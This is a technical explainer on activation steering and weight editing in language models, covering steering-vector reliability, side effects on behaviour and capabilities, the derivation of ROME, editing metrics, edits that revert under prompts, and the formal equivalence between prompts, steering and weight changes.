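The denominator is the sum of the activations' variances within each group. In the two-dimensional example, $\lVert v \rVert^2$ is 4. If each number has a variance of 1 within each group, the denominator is also 4 and the SNR is 1. If each variance is 4, the SNR falls to 0.25. The SNR had a correlation of 0.76 with the slope. In artificial data where Bhattarai and Alhanai knew the true direction, it also tracked how closely the computed vector matched that direction.

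*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) seems to contradict this, though the two results may well be compatible. Across 50 behaviours, the size of the difference between positive and negative activations explained almost none of the variation in how strongly steered replies expressed the trait ($R^2 = 0.002$). Unlike SNR, the raw difference does not account for the spread within each group. The outcomes also differ, since Bhattarai and Alhanai measured a choice between two answers, while the 50-behaviour study scored what the model wrote.

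### Paired answers and whole replies

A metric that compares two tokens does not measure changes in the others. Suppose a model gives the desired letter a score of 3, the undesired letter 2 and an irrelevant token 0, and strong steering changes these scores to 4, 2 and 8. The preference $m$ doubles from 1 to 2, as in the first example. But the probability of the desired letter falls from 71% to 2%, because the model now nearly always writes the irrelevant token.

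An open-ended reply also has hundreds of tokens, rather than the single token of a multiple-choice answer. If the code adds the vector at each token, the model continues from text that steering has already altered, so small distortions can build up. Panickssery and colleagues found that open-ended text got worse at larger multipliers, so they limited the range of multipliers they used.

Raj tested how far success on paired answers carries over. He chose vectors and strengths on multiple-choice questions for four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, then used the same settings for open-ended replies. A language model that didn't know which replies had been steered scored each one from 0 to 4 for the behaviour:

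| | Steered away | Not steered | Steered towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | about 2.08 | 1.86 | about 2.08 |

Steering raised and lowered sycophancy as intended. It could reduce refusal but not increase it, and it slightly raised hallucination whichever way the vector pointed. Some steered replies from Llama 3.1 didn't finish even with a limit of 4,096 tokens, and Raj had to drop those cases. The test used only 24 prompts per behaviour, and he didn't check the judge's scores against human ratings. Still, the hallucination result is what we would expect if the vector mostly disrupted the model's writing instead of controlling its truthfulness.

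Bhattarai and Alhanai tested only multiple-choice answers, and they acknowledge that better separation might go with a steeper slope and less fluent text. Their SNR is therefore a reasonable way to decide which vectors to try first, but someone who wants a model to write formal letters still has to read the output to check that the steering worked.

### When steerability appears during pretraining

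*How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (She, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the word "controllability" in its title but measures linear steerability, meaning whether adding a vector to the activations changes the output. The researchers examined checkpoints (saved copies) of CrystalCoder, a 7-billion-parameter model, from different stages of its pretraining. They first gave each checkpoint a little instruction tuning so that it could hold a conversation. They then computed a vector for each of six emotions, using the direction in which the differences between paired scenarios varied most, and added it in the ten highest layers. ChatGPT rated the emotion in the replies.

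The anger vector had no notable effect until about 68% of the way through training, when its effect rose sharply. Fear also became steerable fairly early. Sadness, surprise and disgust became steerable later and responded more weakly, and some of those results were still inconclusive at the end of training.

Prompts could make the model express anger well before the vector worked, at checkpoints where She and colleagues found no steerability. They suggest that for steering to work, a concept must be present inside the model and also separable along a line. Their measurements of the activations fit this. Before 48% of training, the anger vector looked like noise in every layer, and after 68% it closely matched the activations in the higher layers.

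Moskvoretskii and colleagues found working steering vectors in OLMo-3-7B after just 0.22% of pretraining. They studied four traits: evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous. At each checkpoint, they prompted the model to show a trait or its opposite, kept only the coherent replies that did so, and took the difference between the two groups' average activations. Steerable directions may form even earlier, but this method can't extract them until the model writes coherent text.

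The traits became steerable at different points in this model's training too. The evil vector reached its full effect after about 12 billion tokens of text, but humour was barely steerable by the end. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones (1 would mean the same direction), but they still worked on the finished chat model, after instruction tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. A second model, Apertus-8B, gave broadly similar results, although its first public checkpoint comes 1.4% of the way through training.

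The gap between 68% and 0.22% probably reflects the methods as well as the models. Moskvoretskii and colleagues scaled the steering strength to the length of the activations, while She and colleagues used the same raw strength at every checkpoint. Activation length changes substantially during pretraining, so a fixed strength could be too weak at one checkpoint and too strong at another. Moskvoretskii and colleagues also discarded examples that failed to show the trait, which should give cleaner vectors, and they counted any significant shift, even a small one. In one comparison, the evil vector raised the average score from 1.6 to about 14 out of 100. Neither 68% nor 0.22% is the point at which language models become controllable, or even steerable in general.

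### Side effects on other behaviours

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered one behaviour at a time and measured the effect on a fixed list of 67 behaviours. They used Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each behaviour, they found the range of steering strengths at which the text didn't break down and generated replies at five strengths within it. Another language model then scored every reply from 1 to 4 on each of the 67 behaviours. Between 47 and 52 of the behaviours were steerable in each model.

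Steering one behaviour significantly changed 22 to 33 others on average, depending on the model, or 33% to 50% of all pairs tested. The median significant side effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points across the usable range of strengths, while random vectors changed scores by only about 0.007. The number of side effects differed a lot between behaviours. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards initiative affected 36 other behaviours, while steering the detection of harmful intent affected 9.

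A single pattern, a trade-off between elaborate and terse replies, accounted for about 64% of the variation in these effects. Someone who steers for formality might therefore also get more explanation than they wanted. Reply length alone explained at most 19% of the effects, so longer answers don't fully account for the pattern.

The angle between two steering vectors explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. One reason is that side effects aren't symmetric. In 18% to 26% of the pairs of behaviours that significantly affected each other, the two effects had opposite signs. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

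This can happen even in two dimensions. Let behaviour A have the vector $v_A = (2,0)$ and the readout $w_A = (1,-1)$, as before, and let behaviour B have $v_B = (1,2)$ and $w_B = (1,1)$. Each vector increases its own behaviour. Steering A changes B by $w_B \cdot v_A = 2$, but steering B changes A by $w_A \cdot v_B = -1$. The angle between $v_A$ and $v_B$ is the same in both cases, so it can't predict both signs.

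Ong and colleagues made better forecasts by treating the two behaviours differently, as the example does. From ordinary, unsteered text they estimated a matrix $W$ that describes how activations change between the steered layer and a later one, and a readout $r_j$ for each behaviour $j$ at the later layer. The predicted effect of steering $i$ on $j$ is

$$\hat M_{ij} = (W v_i) \cdot r_j$$

For the largest predicted effects, this method got the sign right in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. It predicted the size of an effect less well, and the size depended mostly on how easily the affected behaviour changes in general. The study's main weakness is its use of a language model for scoring. A second model's scores closely matched the first's, but blind human ratings reproduced the first model's ordering on only four of fifteen prominent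 behaviours.

### Side effects on capabilities

Steering can also make a model worse at unrelated tasks. Panickssery and colleagues found little change on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Raj used a stricter test, measuring how much one can steer if accuracy may fall by no more than 1, 3 or 5 percentage points on MMLU and two other tests, of science questions and common sense. He counted the loss at the pessimistic end of its confidence interval. For each of the 56 combinations of four models, seven behaviours and two directions, he chose the layer with the largest effect, then the strength that shifted the behaviour most within the limit. He then tested these settings, unchanged, on new questions.

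| Allowed loss | Combinations with any steering | Still effective and within budget on new questions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% |

The shares leave out the combinations for which the best choice was not to steer. Counting those, only 9 of 56 combinations (16%) gave usable steering under the strictest limit on capability loss. Most failures under that limit were on the capability tests, since 23 of the 24 vectors still shifted behaviour as intended. With 1,200 to 1,500 questions per test, it is hard to show that a loss is below one point, so some of these failures may be due to chance.

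The budget limited losses only on the tests it covered. With the 3-point settings, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell by an average of 10.2 points, but this figure comes from 64 problems, and the drop was statistically clear in only 14 of the 56 conditions. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, rose by 6.6% on Wikipedia text, and rose more with stronger steering.

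Side effects can also grow when the prompts are in a different language. When Yang and colleagues switched from English prompts to Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish ones, the difference-of-means vectors in the smaller Gemma model added as much of the target concept as before (0.31 points), but the loss of fluency rose from 0.26 to 0.58 points and the loss of relevance from 0.27 to 0.61.

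## Weight editing: changing one stored association

A steering vector affects every reply the code adds it to, whatever the question. Weight editing is meant to be narrower. In the Lyon example, the editor wants to make a lasting change to the answer to one question, however someone words it, without changing any other answer.

### The task as a constrained problem

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Large Language Models*, state this aim formally. Let $x_e$ be the query, $y_e$ the new answer, $f_\theta$ the original model and $f_{\theta'}$ the edited one. The edit divides all inputs into a set $I$ that it should affect and a set $O$ that it should not:

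$$f_{\theta'}(x) = y_e \ \text{ for every } x \text{ in } I, \qquad f_{\theta'}(x) = f_\theta(x) \ \text{ for every } x \text{ in } O$$

"The capital of France is" and its paraphrases belong to $I$, and "The capital of Italy is" belongs to $O$. Some questions fit neither set. If the capital of France is Lyon, the river that flows through the capital is no longer the Seine, so that answer should change, but not to "Lyon". It is less clear whether the French president should now live in Lyon. Someone has to decide how far the edit should reach, and test sets differ on this.

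### How ROME changes one matrix

The best-known editing method is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). Meng, Bau and colleagues developed it from an experiment on GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers. They added noise to the vectors for the subject of a sentence, such as "The Space Needle", which lowered the probability of the right answer ("Seattle") by 18.6 percentage points on average. They then restored one activation at a time from a run without noise. Restoring the activation at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points, and most of this effect came from the feed-forward blocks in the middle layers. They concluded that these blocks recall facts about the subject, although *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) questions whether a successful edit shows where a model stores a fact.

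A feed-forward block contains two matrices. The first, followed by a nonlinear function, turns the incoming vector into a key $k$. The second, $W$, turns the key into a value $v = Wk$, which the block adds to the vector it received. These keys and values are separate from those in attention. ROME treats $W$ as a memory that returns information about France when it receives the key for France. Editing the memory requires the key, a new value, and a change to $W$ that makes it map the key to that value.

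To compute the key $k_*$, the program runs the model on 50 short random texts that each end in "France" and averages the keys at the last token. To find the value $v_*$, it searches for a vector that makes "Lyon" the likely continuation of "The capital of France is" when that vector replaces the block's output at "France". The search also penalises changes to how the model continues "France is a", so that the model still treats France as a country. This search is much like training a steering vector for one token. Some methods also turn ordinary steering vectors into weight edits.

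The last step is to change $W$ while disturbing its other associations as little as possible. Let the columns of $K$ be the keys already in use and the columns of $V$ their values. Meng and colleagues assume that the original $W$ is the best least-squares fit between them, so $WKK^\top = VK^\top$. The new matrix $\hat W$ should solve

$$\min_{\hat W}\ \tfrac12 \lVert \hat W K - V \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat W k_* = v_*$$

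With a vector $\Lambda$ of Lagrange multipliers for the constraint, setting the derivative with respect to $\hat W$ to zero gives

$$\hat W K K^\top = V K^\top + \Lambda k_*^\top$$

Subtracting the condition for $W$ and writing $C = KK^\top$ leaves $(\hat W - W)\,C = \Lambda k_*^\top$. If $C$ is invertible, then

$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}$$

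where the constraint $\hat W k_* = v_*$ determines $\Lambda$. The change is a column multiplied by a row, which is a matrix of rank one. Nobody needs to list the facts stored in the model, because $C$ is proportional to the uncentred covariance of the keys, which Meng and colleagues estimated once from a sample of Wikipedia text.

The formula also gives the side effect on any other key $k$:

$$(\hat W - W)\,k = (v_* - Wk_*)\,\frac{k_*^\top C^{-1} k}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}$$

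Suppose keys and values have only two numbers, and $W$ and $C$ are both the identity matrix. The edit should map the key $(1,0)$ to the value $(0,1)$. Then $v_* - Wk_* = (-1,1)$, and

$$\hat W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The key $(0,1)$ is at right angles to the edited key, so it still gives $(0,1)$. But the key $(0.6, 0.8)$, which used to give $(0.6, 0.8)$, now gives $(0, 1.4)$. It receives 60% of the change intended for $(1,0)$ because its overlap with that key is 0.6. If this were the key for Belgium, an edit about France would also affect answers about Belgium.

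The covariance $C$ determines which keys the method protects. Suppose the edited key is $(1,1)$. If $C$ is the identity, the keys $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ each receive half of the change. If the second number in the key varies more in ordinary text, so that $C$ has 1 and 4 on its diagonal, $(1,0)$ receives 80% of the change and $(0,1)$ only 20%. The method thus shifts the damage from directions the model uses a lot to those it uses less.

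The key represents France rather than its capital, because the program averages it over random texts. Whether the edit also changes the answer about France's currency therefore depends mostly on the search for $v_*$. Edits also work in only one direction. "Lyon is the capital of" needs a separate edit because its subject is Lyon, which has a different key.

### Four measures of an edit

Researchers usually score edits on reliability, generality, locality and portability. Let $f'(x)$ be the edited model's answer to question $x$, and let

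$$A(Q) = \frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{(x,y) \in Q} \mathbb{1}[\,f'(x) = y\,]$$

be the share of questions in a set $Q$ that get the desired answer $y$. If $E$ contains the edited queries, $N$ their paraphrases, $D$ questions about consequences of the edits and $O$ unrelated questions, then

$$\text{reliability} = A(E), \qquad \text{generality} = A(N), \qquad \text{portability} = A(D)$$

$$\text{locality} = \frac{1}{|O|} \sum_{x \in O} \mathbb{1}[\,f'(x) = f(x)\,]$$

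| Measure | Example question | Answer after a perfect edit |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The capital of France is | Lyon |
| Generality | Which city is France's capital? | Lyon |
| Locality | The capital of Italy is | The same as before |
| Portability | Which river flows through the capital of France? | The Rhône (or the Saône) |

Locality compares the model's answers before and after an edit, so a model that wrongly gave Milan as the capital of Italy should still do so after an unrelated edit. Yao and colleagues introduced portability because paraphrases often change only a few words. They tested three kinds of consequence. After ROME edits, GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, scored 37% on questions that used another name for the subject, 46% on reversed questions and 51% on questions that needed one further step of reasoning. The low score for other names makes sense because a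 different name produces a different key in ROME.

The scores depend heavily on the test questions. Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a dataset of false facts, with edits such as changing the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English. They tested locality on closely related subjects, such as other native speakers of French. For GPT-2 XL, the share of these questions on which the model preferred the right answer fell from 78.1% to 75.4% after ROME edits and to 40.4% after ordinary fine-tuning of one layer. An older dataset, zsRE, tests locality on random unrelated facts, and the same kind of fine-tuning lowered accuracy there only from 24.2% to 23.2%.

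Studies also define success differently. In the CounterFact tests, an edit counted as successful if it made the new answer more probable than the old one, even if a third answer was more probable than both. By this standard, ROME scored 100% on the edited queries and 96.4% on paraphrases. Volunteers also compared text from models edited with ROME to text from models edited with a more restrained kind of fine-tuning. They found ROME's text more consistent with the new fact but somewhat less fluent.

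### Editability, intrinsic and extrinsic

Whether a single edit succeeds depends on the model, the editing method and the fact being changed. Editability is how easily a model can be edited in general. It is intrinsic if it comes from the model's own weights and extrinsic if it comes from a separate editing tool.

Sinitsin, Plokhotnyuk and colleagues (2020), in *Editable Neural Networks*, trained models to be intrinsically editable. Their editor is plain gradient descent, which adjusts the weights for up to $k$ steps until the model gives the desired answer. During the model's original training, the program repeatedly makes trial edits and minimises

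$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{base}}(\theta) + c_{\text{edit}} \max(0,\, l_e(\hat\theta)) + c_{\text{loc}}\, \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,p_{\hat\theta}(y \mid x)\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{base}}$ is the ordinary training loss, $\hat\theta$ is the weights after the trial edit, and $l_e$ is a number that stays above zero until the edit succeeds. The second term penalises edits that don't succeed within $k$ steps, and the third penalises changes to the model's other predictions. Training therefore favours weights that perform well on the original task and are easy to edit.

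"Editable Neural Networks" tested editable training on image classification and machine translation. One test edited an image classifier 1,000 times, each time starting from the original weights and assigning a random label to one image. With the best gradient editor, an edit to the ordinary model changed its overall error rate by an average of 1.77 percentage points. Editable training reduced the average change to 0.86 points and left the error rate before editing at about 6.3%. A stronger locality penalty reduced the change further, to 0.65 points, but raised the error rate before editing to 7.19%. All edits succeeded in all three cases, so the success rate alone would not show the difference in editability.

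Training a very large model this way takes a lot of computation. Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, instead left the model's weights alone and trained small editor networks, a method they called MEND. When someone supplies a correction, the program computes the gradient that fine-tuning would use, and the editor networks convert it into a more targeted change. For a matrix of $d \times d$ weights, the gradient has $d^2$ entries, but for a single token it is the product of two vectors, $\delta u^\top$. The editor transforms these vectors into $\tilde\delta$ and $\tilde u$, and the new weights are

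$$\tilde W = W - \alpha\, \tilde\delta\, \tilde u^\top$$

With $d = 10{,}000$, the editor handles 20,000 numbers rather than 100 million. It is trained to make the model give the new answer to paraphrases without changing its predictions on unrelated text. This editability is extrinsic because, without the editor networks, the model is no easier to edit than before.

How reliably a model can be edited also depends on the editing method. Yao and colleagues found that ROME had a reliability of 99.8% on GPT-NeoX-20B but only 36.9% on OPT-13B, using the same dataset. They attribute the failure to ROME's formula, which requires inverting a matrix, $C$, that can't be inverted in OPT-13B. An editor that doesn't invert this matrix wouldn't have this problem.

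### What high scores can hide

An edited model can do well on the usual tests and still return to the old answer when the prompt mentions it. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, call this superficial editing. In their definition, the model gives the new answer $o^*$ to a query $x$ but the old answer $o$ when some prefix $a$ comes first:

$$f'(x) = o^*, \qquad f'(a \oplus x) = o$$

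In one test of edited models, each query followed a prefix, which was a Wikipedia summary of the old answer, the old answer repeated, or a question like "Is Paris the capital of France?" The seven methods tested included MEMIT, which extends ROME to many facts at once by spreading the changes over several layers, and AlphaEdit, which restricts changes to directions that don't overlap with the keys of facts to be preserved. Llama-3-8B-Instruct edited with AlphaEdit gave the new answer to every edited query, but it reverted to the old answer 72.5% of the time when a Wikipedia summary came first. The reversion rates for ROME and MEMIT were 55.0% and 52.8%.

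These numbers overstate how often edits fail in general, because Xie and colleagues built the test from cases where they had already observed superficial editing. The Wikipedia prefix can also be unfair, because an article about Paris usually states that it is the capital of France, and a model that follows its prompt should arguably accept this. Prefixes that only repeat a word, such as "Paris", assert nothing, but AlphaEdit's edits still reverted 68.2% of the time with them. Some of these reversions may occur because repeating a word makes it more likely even in unedited models.

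Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested whether edited models take account of the word "not" in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*. They used nine editing methods, each with 2,000 edits per dataset, on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. After an edit that changes Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue to English, a model should not complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". Llama-3 edited with MEMIT gave the new answer for 98.2% of ordinary CounterFact queries, but also for 69.4% of negated ones. Even when the edit used the negated sentence ("is not English"), the model answered the ordinary query with "English" 81.5% of the time.

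This is fairly unsurprising given how these methods work. They compute the key from the person's name and choose the value only to make the word "English" more likely. Nothing in the procedure teaches the model when not to produce that word. Liu and colleagues conclude that edits probably exploit shortcuts, much as adversarial attacks do, instead of changing what the model represents about the person.

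However, their claim that every method collapses on every dataset is too strong. On the Wiki-Counterfact dataset, MEMIT gave the new answer to 77.5% of ordinary queries and only 6.2% of negated ones. The main results also lack a baseline from the unedited models. If the original Llama-3 often completed "is not" with "French", part of the problem is the model's handling of negation.

In a second test, Liu and colleagues asked edited models whether a statement of the new fact was true or false. Qwen2.5 edited with MEMIT gave the new answer to 93.4% of CounterFact queries but judged the matching statement correctly only 37.3% of the time. Random guessing would score about 50%, so the old fact may still have influenced the judgement. Because the correct answer was always "true", a general tendency to answer "false" would also produce a low score.

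In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence that the old fact survives. They used 3,000 edits to train a mask that switches off some of the weights in an edited matrix. They aimed to make the model prefer the original answers again, while switching off few weights and keeping its other behaviour close to the original. They wanted to know whether the same mask would also undo edits outside its training set.

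In tests of ROME and MEMIT on three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, masks that switched off 4.5% to 15.3% of the weights in one edited layer reversed 68% to 82% of new edits. Without a mask, the edited models preferred the old answer at most 7.2% of the time. The mask's training did not include the old answers for the new subjects, so those answers must have remained in the model. When Holmov and colleagues applied the mask during editing, ROME's success rate fell from 98% to 38%.

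They propose that the edited layer writes an unusually strong signal, which later attention blocks pick up at the expense of the original fact. In GPT-2 XL, the new answers had an average probability of 87% after ROME edits, compared with 4.5% for the original answers before editing. The exact role of attention is less certain, because the mask removes both the strong signal and the extra attention that follows it. Some edits also work without the masked weights, as the remaining 38% success rate shows. Still, the reversals are good evidence that ROME and MEMIT mostly suppress the old fact without erasing it, which would help explain why mentioning Paris can bring it back. The study didn't cover AlphaEdit or MEND, so they may work differently.

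Suppressing the old answer may be enough for a company that wants correct replies to direct questions, but not for one that wants to remove private information. Judging ROME as a finished product is a little unfair, because Meng and colleagues presented it as a tool for studying how models store facts and warned that edited models still make up plausible but false details.

### Editing through the prompt

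"Editing" refers both to a goal, changing one fact while leaving others alone, and to a mechanism, changing selected weights. Prompting can achieve the goal without changing any weights, and researchers disagree about whether to call this editing. Yao and colleagues include methods that store new facts outside the model and add them to the prompt, while Liu and colleagues don't count these as true model editing.

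One such method, IKE (in-context knowledge editing), puts the new fact and worked examples before the question. Yao and colleagues compared it with ROME on GPT-J. On CounterFact, both had a reliability of over 99%, but IKE's locality was only 35.6%, compared with 93.6% for ROME, because the added text can influence answers to unrelated questions. IKE did better on portability, with 89% for other names, 93% for reversed questions and 55% for questions that need a further step.

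Some facts are easier to change this way than others. For *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) trained models on Wikipedia and recorded which people, places and other entities each piece of training text mentioned. They then gave a model with 1 billion parameters prompts such as "The capital of France is Rome. The capital of France is" and checked whether it continued with "Rome". This worked more often when the subject and the original answer had rarely appeared together in training, and for facts that the model had alternately got right and wrong during training. Paris is probably one of the harder answers to replace, because it must appear with France very often.

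IKE's poor locality has a fairly simple remedy, which is to add the new fact only when it is relevant. He, Song and Sun (2025), in *Knowledge Updating?*, call their version selective contextual reasoning (SCR). A search program finds stored facts that resemble the question, and the language model picks the one that matches, if any. Only then does the software add that fact to the prompt. They compared SCR with ten editing methods, applying all the edits in a dataset one after another before testing. The results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 839 edits from WikiData include:

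| | Reliability | Generality | Locality | Portability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.1% | 0.1% | 100% | 7.9% |
| ROME | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| AlphaEdit | 58.5% | 42.4% | 16.9% | 13.8% |
| GRACE | 95.4% | 0.1% | 98.4% | 8.0% |
| SCR | 92.4% | 83.6% | 98.0% | 35.3% |

GRACE stores replacement activations and uses them when the current activation is close enough to a stored one. It had the highest reliability, but its edits almost never worked when the prompt was reworded, and its portability was about the same as with no edit. SCR did best on reworded prompts and portability, and nearly matched GRACE on locality.

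ROME's developers intended it for one fact at a time, so its near-zero scores don't mean that its individual edits fail. On Llama-2, its average over the four measures was 44.8% after ten edits and zero after 100. The formula for side effects suggests that this happens because each edit slightly changes the output for overlapping keys, including those of earlier edits, and these changes accumulate in the same matrix. He et al. measured this growing drift in the weights. AlphaEdit, which was intended for repeated edits, lasted much better on Llama-3.1, but it also scored zero on Llama-2, possibly because its settings had been chosen for Llama-3.

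Prompting doesn't solve the problem of consequences either. SCR's portability was 35.3%, so the model still got most of these questions wrong, although some of the errors may come from the dataset. In one published example, the edit makes Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, but the correct answer to a question that uses a shorter form of his name is given as "USA". This contradicts the definition of portability, so it is either a misprint or a flaw in the data. SCR also depends on how well the model uses its prompt. With the older Llama-2, SCR's reliability on the same dataset was only 52.3%.

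The two approaches also differ in what the operator has to maintain. With SCR, the operator can correct or delete a stored sentence at any time, but has to run the search and a relevance check for each question. Because SCR leaves the weights unchanged, anyone who downloads them without the stored facts will still get Paris.

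## Whether one mechanism can reproduce another

SCR gets the result of a weight edit by changing the prompt, and DIAL imitates a prompt by changing activations. These substitutions suggest that the differences between mechanisms may matter less than they seem to. Several papers since 2025 support this view by expressing steering as a weight change or a prompt as an edit. Other work finds that the mechanisms leave a model in different internal states, and includes a proof that a steered state almost never matches one that a prompt can produce.

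### One formula for steering and weight changes

Many steps in a language model multiply a vector by a matrix of weights and then add a fixed vector, the bias. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, use one formula for interventions on such a step:

$$h' = (W + m_1 \Delta W)\,h + (b + m_2 \Delta b)$$

Here $h$ is the incoming vector, $h'$ is the outgoing one, and $m_1$ and $m_2$ set the strength of each change. Steering changes only the bias, because adding a vector to the output is the same as adding it to $b$. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a parameter-efficient form of fine-tuning, changes only the matrix. It freezes $W$ and trains $\Delta W$ as the product of two thin matrices. Local fine-tuning trains a chosen part of the network and can change both terms.

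The shift that an intervention adds to the output is

$$\Delta h = m_1 \Delta W\,h + m_2 \Delta b$$

Only the first term contains $h$, so steering adds the same shift to every input, while the shift from a weight change depends on the input. Suppose the steering vector is $(2,0)$, the weight change is a matrix with 1 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere, and both have a strength of 0.5:

| Input $h$ | Shift from steering | Shift from the weight change |
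|---|---|---|
| $(2,1)$ | $(1,0)$ | $(1,0)$ |
| $(0,3)$ | $(1,0)$ | $(0,0)$ |
| $(-1,1)$ | $(1,0)$ | $(-0.5,0)$ |

A test on the first input alone would not distinguish the two interventions. A different matrix can match steering on the first two inputs, but no matrix can match it on all three. For example, with $\tfrac13$ and $\tfrac13$ in the top row, zeros below and a strength of 1, the weight change adds $(1,0)$ to the first and second inputs but nothing to the third.

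Permanently adding $m_2 \Delta b$ to the stored bias reproduces steering exactly on every input, provided that the original code steered at every position. If the code left the user's prompt unsteered, as in Panickssery and colleagues' experiments, the permanent bias would steer the prompt as well.

### Preference and utility

Xu and colleagues also compare what these interventions do to a model's answers. They take pairs of answers to the same request, such as a favourable and an unfavourable restaurant review. If the model gives them probabilities $P_+$ and $P_-$, then

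$$\text{preference} = \log \frac{P_+}{P_-}, \qquad \text{utility} = \log \frac{P_+ + P_-}{1 - P_+ - P_-}$$

Preference measures which of the two answers the model favours, and utility measures how much probability it gives to either of them. In the earlier example, strong steering doubled the preference score but made an irrelevant token the most likely, and utility fell from 3.3 to −3.9.

The measure of utility works better for short answers than for long ones. If the two answers are "Yes" and "No", they cover nearly every sensible reply. With two complete reviews, however, a model that shifted its probability to other, equally good reviews would lose utility by this definition.

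Xu and colleagues tested steering vectors, LoRA and local fine-tuning on Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B, at one layer of each model. They trained each intervention and then scaled its strength up and down, which people rarely do with weight changes. All three methods produced similar curves when preference and utility were plotted against strength. Preference rose linearly at small strengths, then levelled off. Utility was highest near a strength of zero and fell in both directions.

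They explain this by supposing that a model's activations normally stay in a limited region, and that the later layers handle them less reliably outside it. Let $D(m)$ be a number that falls from 1 towards 0 as the intervention pushes activations out of the region. Then

$$\text{preference} = (\alpha m + \beta)\,D(m) + c, \qquad \text{utility} = \beta_u D(m) + c_u$$

With $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = c = 0$ and $D(m) = 1/(1 + m^2/10)$, preference rises from 1.8 at $m = 1$ to 3.2 at $m = 3$, then falls to 1.8 at $m = 10$. If utility starts at 4 and $c_u$ is zero, it falls to 3.6, 2.1 and 0.4 at the same strengths.

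Curves of this kind fitted the measurements closely, with $R^2$ above 0.95 in most cases. This is weaker support for the explanation than it sounds, because the full formula for preference has nine adjustable numbers, six of them in $D$, and a formula with that many would fit almost any smooth curve that rises and levels off.

The results also show that interventions described by the same equation can differ widely in how well they work. On a personality test where an unmodified Gemma-2-9B scored 50%, a difference-of-means vector reached 53%, trained vectors 97% to 99%, and trained weight changes 99% to 100%. On this test, whether the intervention was trained mattered far more than whether it changed $W$ or $b$.

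### Rewriting a prompt as a weight change

A prompt changes the incoming vector $h$ through attention but leaves $W$ and $b$ unchanged. In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) showed that one can still calculate a weight change that would have had the same effect.

Consider the feed-forward block that follows attention, and let $W$ be its first matrix. For the current token, attention delivers the vector $a$ if the prompt is absent and $a + \delta$ if it is present. The weight change

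$$\Delta W = \frac{(W\delta)\,a^\top}{\lVert a \rVert^2}$$

makes up for the missing prompt, because

$$(W + \Delta W)\,a = Wa + W\delta\,\frac{a^\top a}{\lVert a \rVert^2} = W(a + \delta)$$

From this point on, the block computes exactly what it would have computed with the prompt. The change has rank one and is the smallest change to $W$, measured by the sum of squared entries, that gives the right result. It follows ROME's formula with the matrix $C$ set to the identity, $a$ as the key and $W(a+\delta)$ as the new value, although ROME edits the block's second matrix.

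Suppose $W$ is the identity, $a = (2,0)$ and the prompt shifts it by $\delta = (0,1)$. Then $\Delta W$ has 0.5 in the bottom left corner and zeros elsewhere, and it turns $(2,0)$ into $(2,1)$, as the prompt does. Now suppose another token has $a = (0,2)$ and the prompt shifts it by $(1,0)$. The first token's weight change has no effect on this token, because $(0,2)$ is at right angles to $(2,0)$, so the second token needs its own weight change.

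Dherin and colleagues call these updates implicit because the model never applies them. It runs with its ordinary weights and the prompt, and the update describes a different computation with the same result. The equivalence is exact but fairly easy to achieve. A matrix has so many entries that some rank-one change will turn any non-zero vector into any desired output, with or without a prompt. The theorem therefore doesn't show that prompts and edits work alike inside the model.

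The simple version leaves out the path that adds a block's input directly to its output. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2025) includes it for models such as Gemma, which have no bias terms to absorb the difference. The method changes two matrices in each block and a vector that scales the block's output. It matches the output of each layer in turn, starting with the first, so that the final token scores match too.

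Experiments tested this on Gemma 3 models with 1 and 4 billion parameters. One prompt asked for a one-sentence weather forecast for Mars from a slightly annoyed robot. With the prompt removed and the weights changed, the model produced almost exactly the same token scores as the original model did with the prompt. However, the program had to calculate new weights for every token, and each calculation began by running the original model with the full prompt. The method is also numerically delicate because it calculates the new scale by dividing by the block's own output. If that output is 0.001 where the prompt made a difference of 1, the scale has to change by 1,000.

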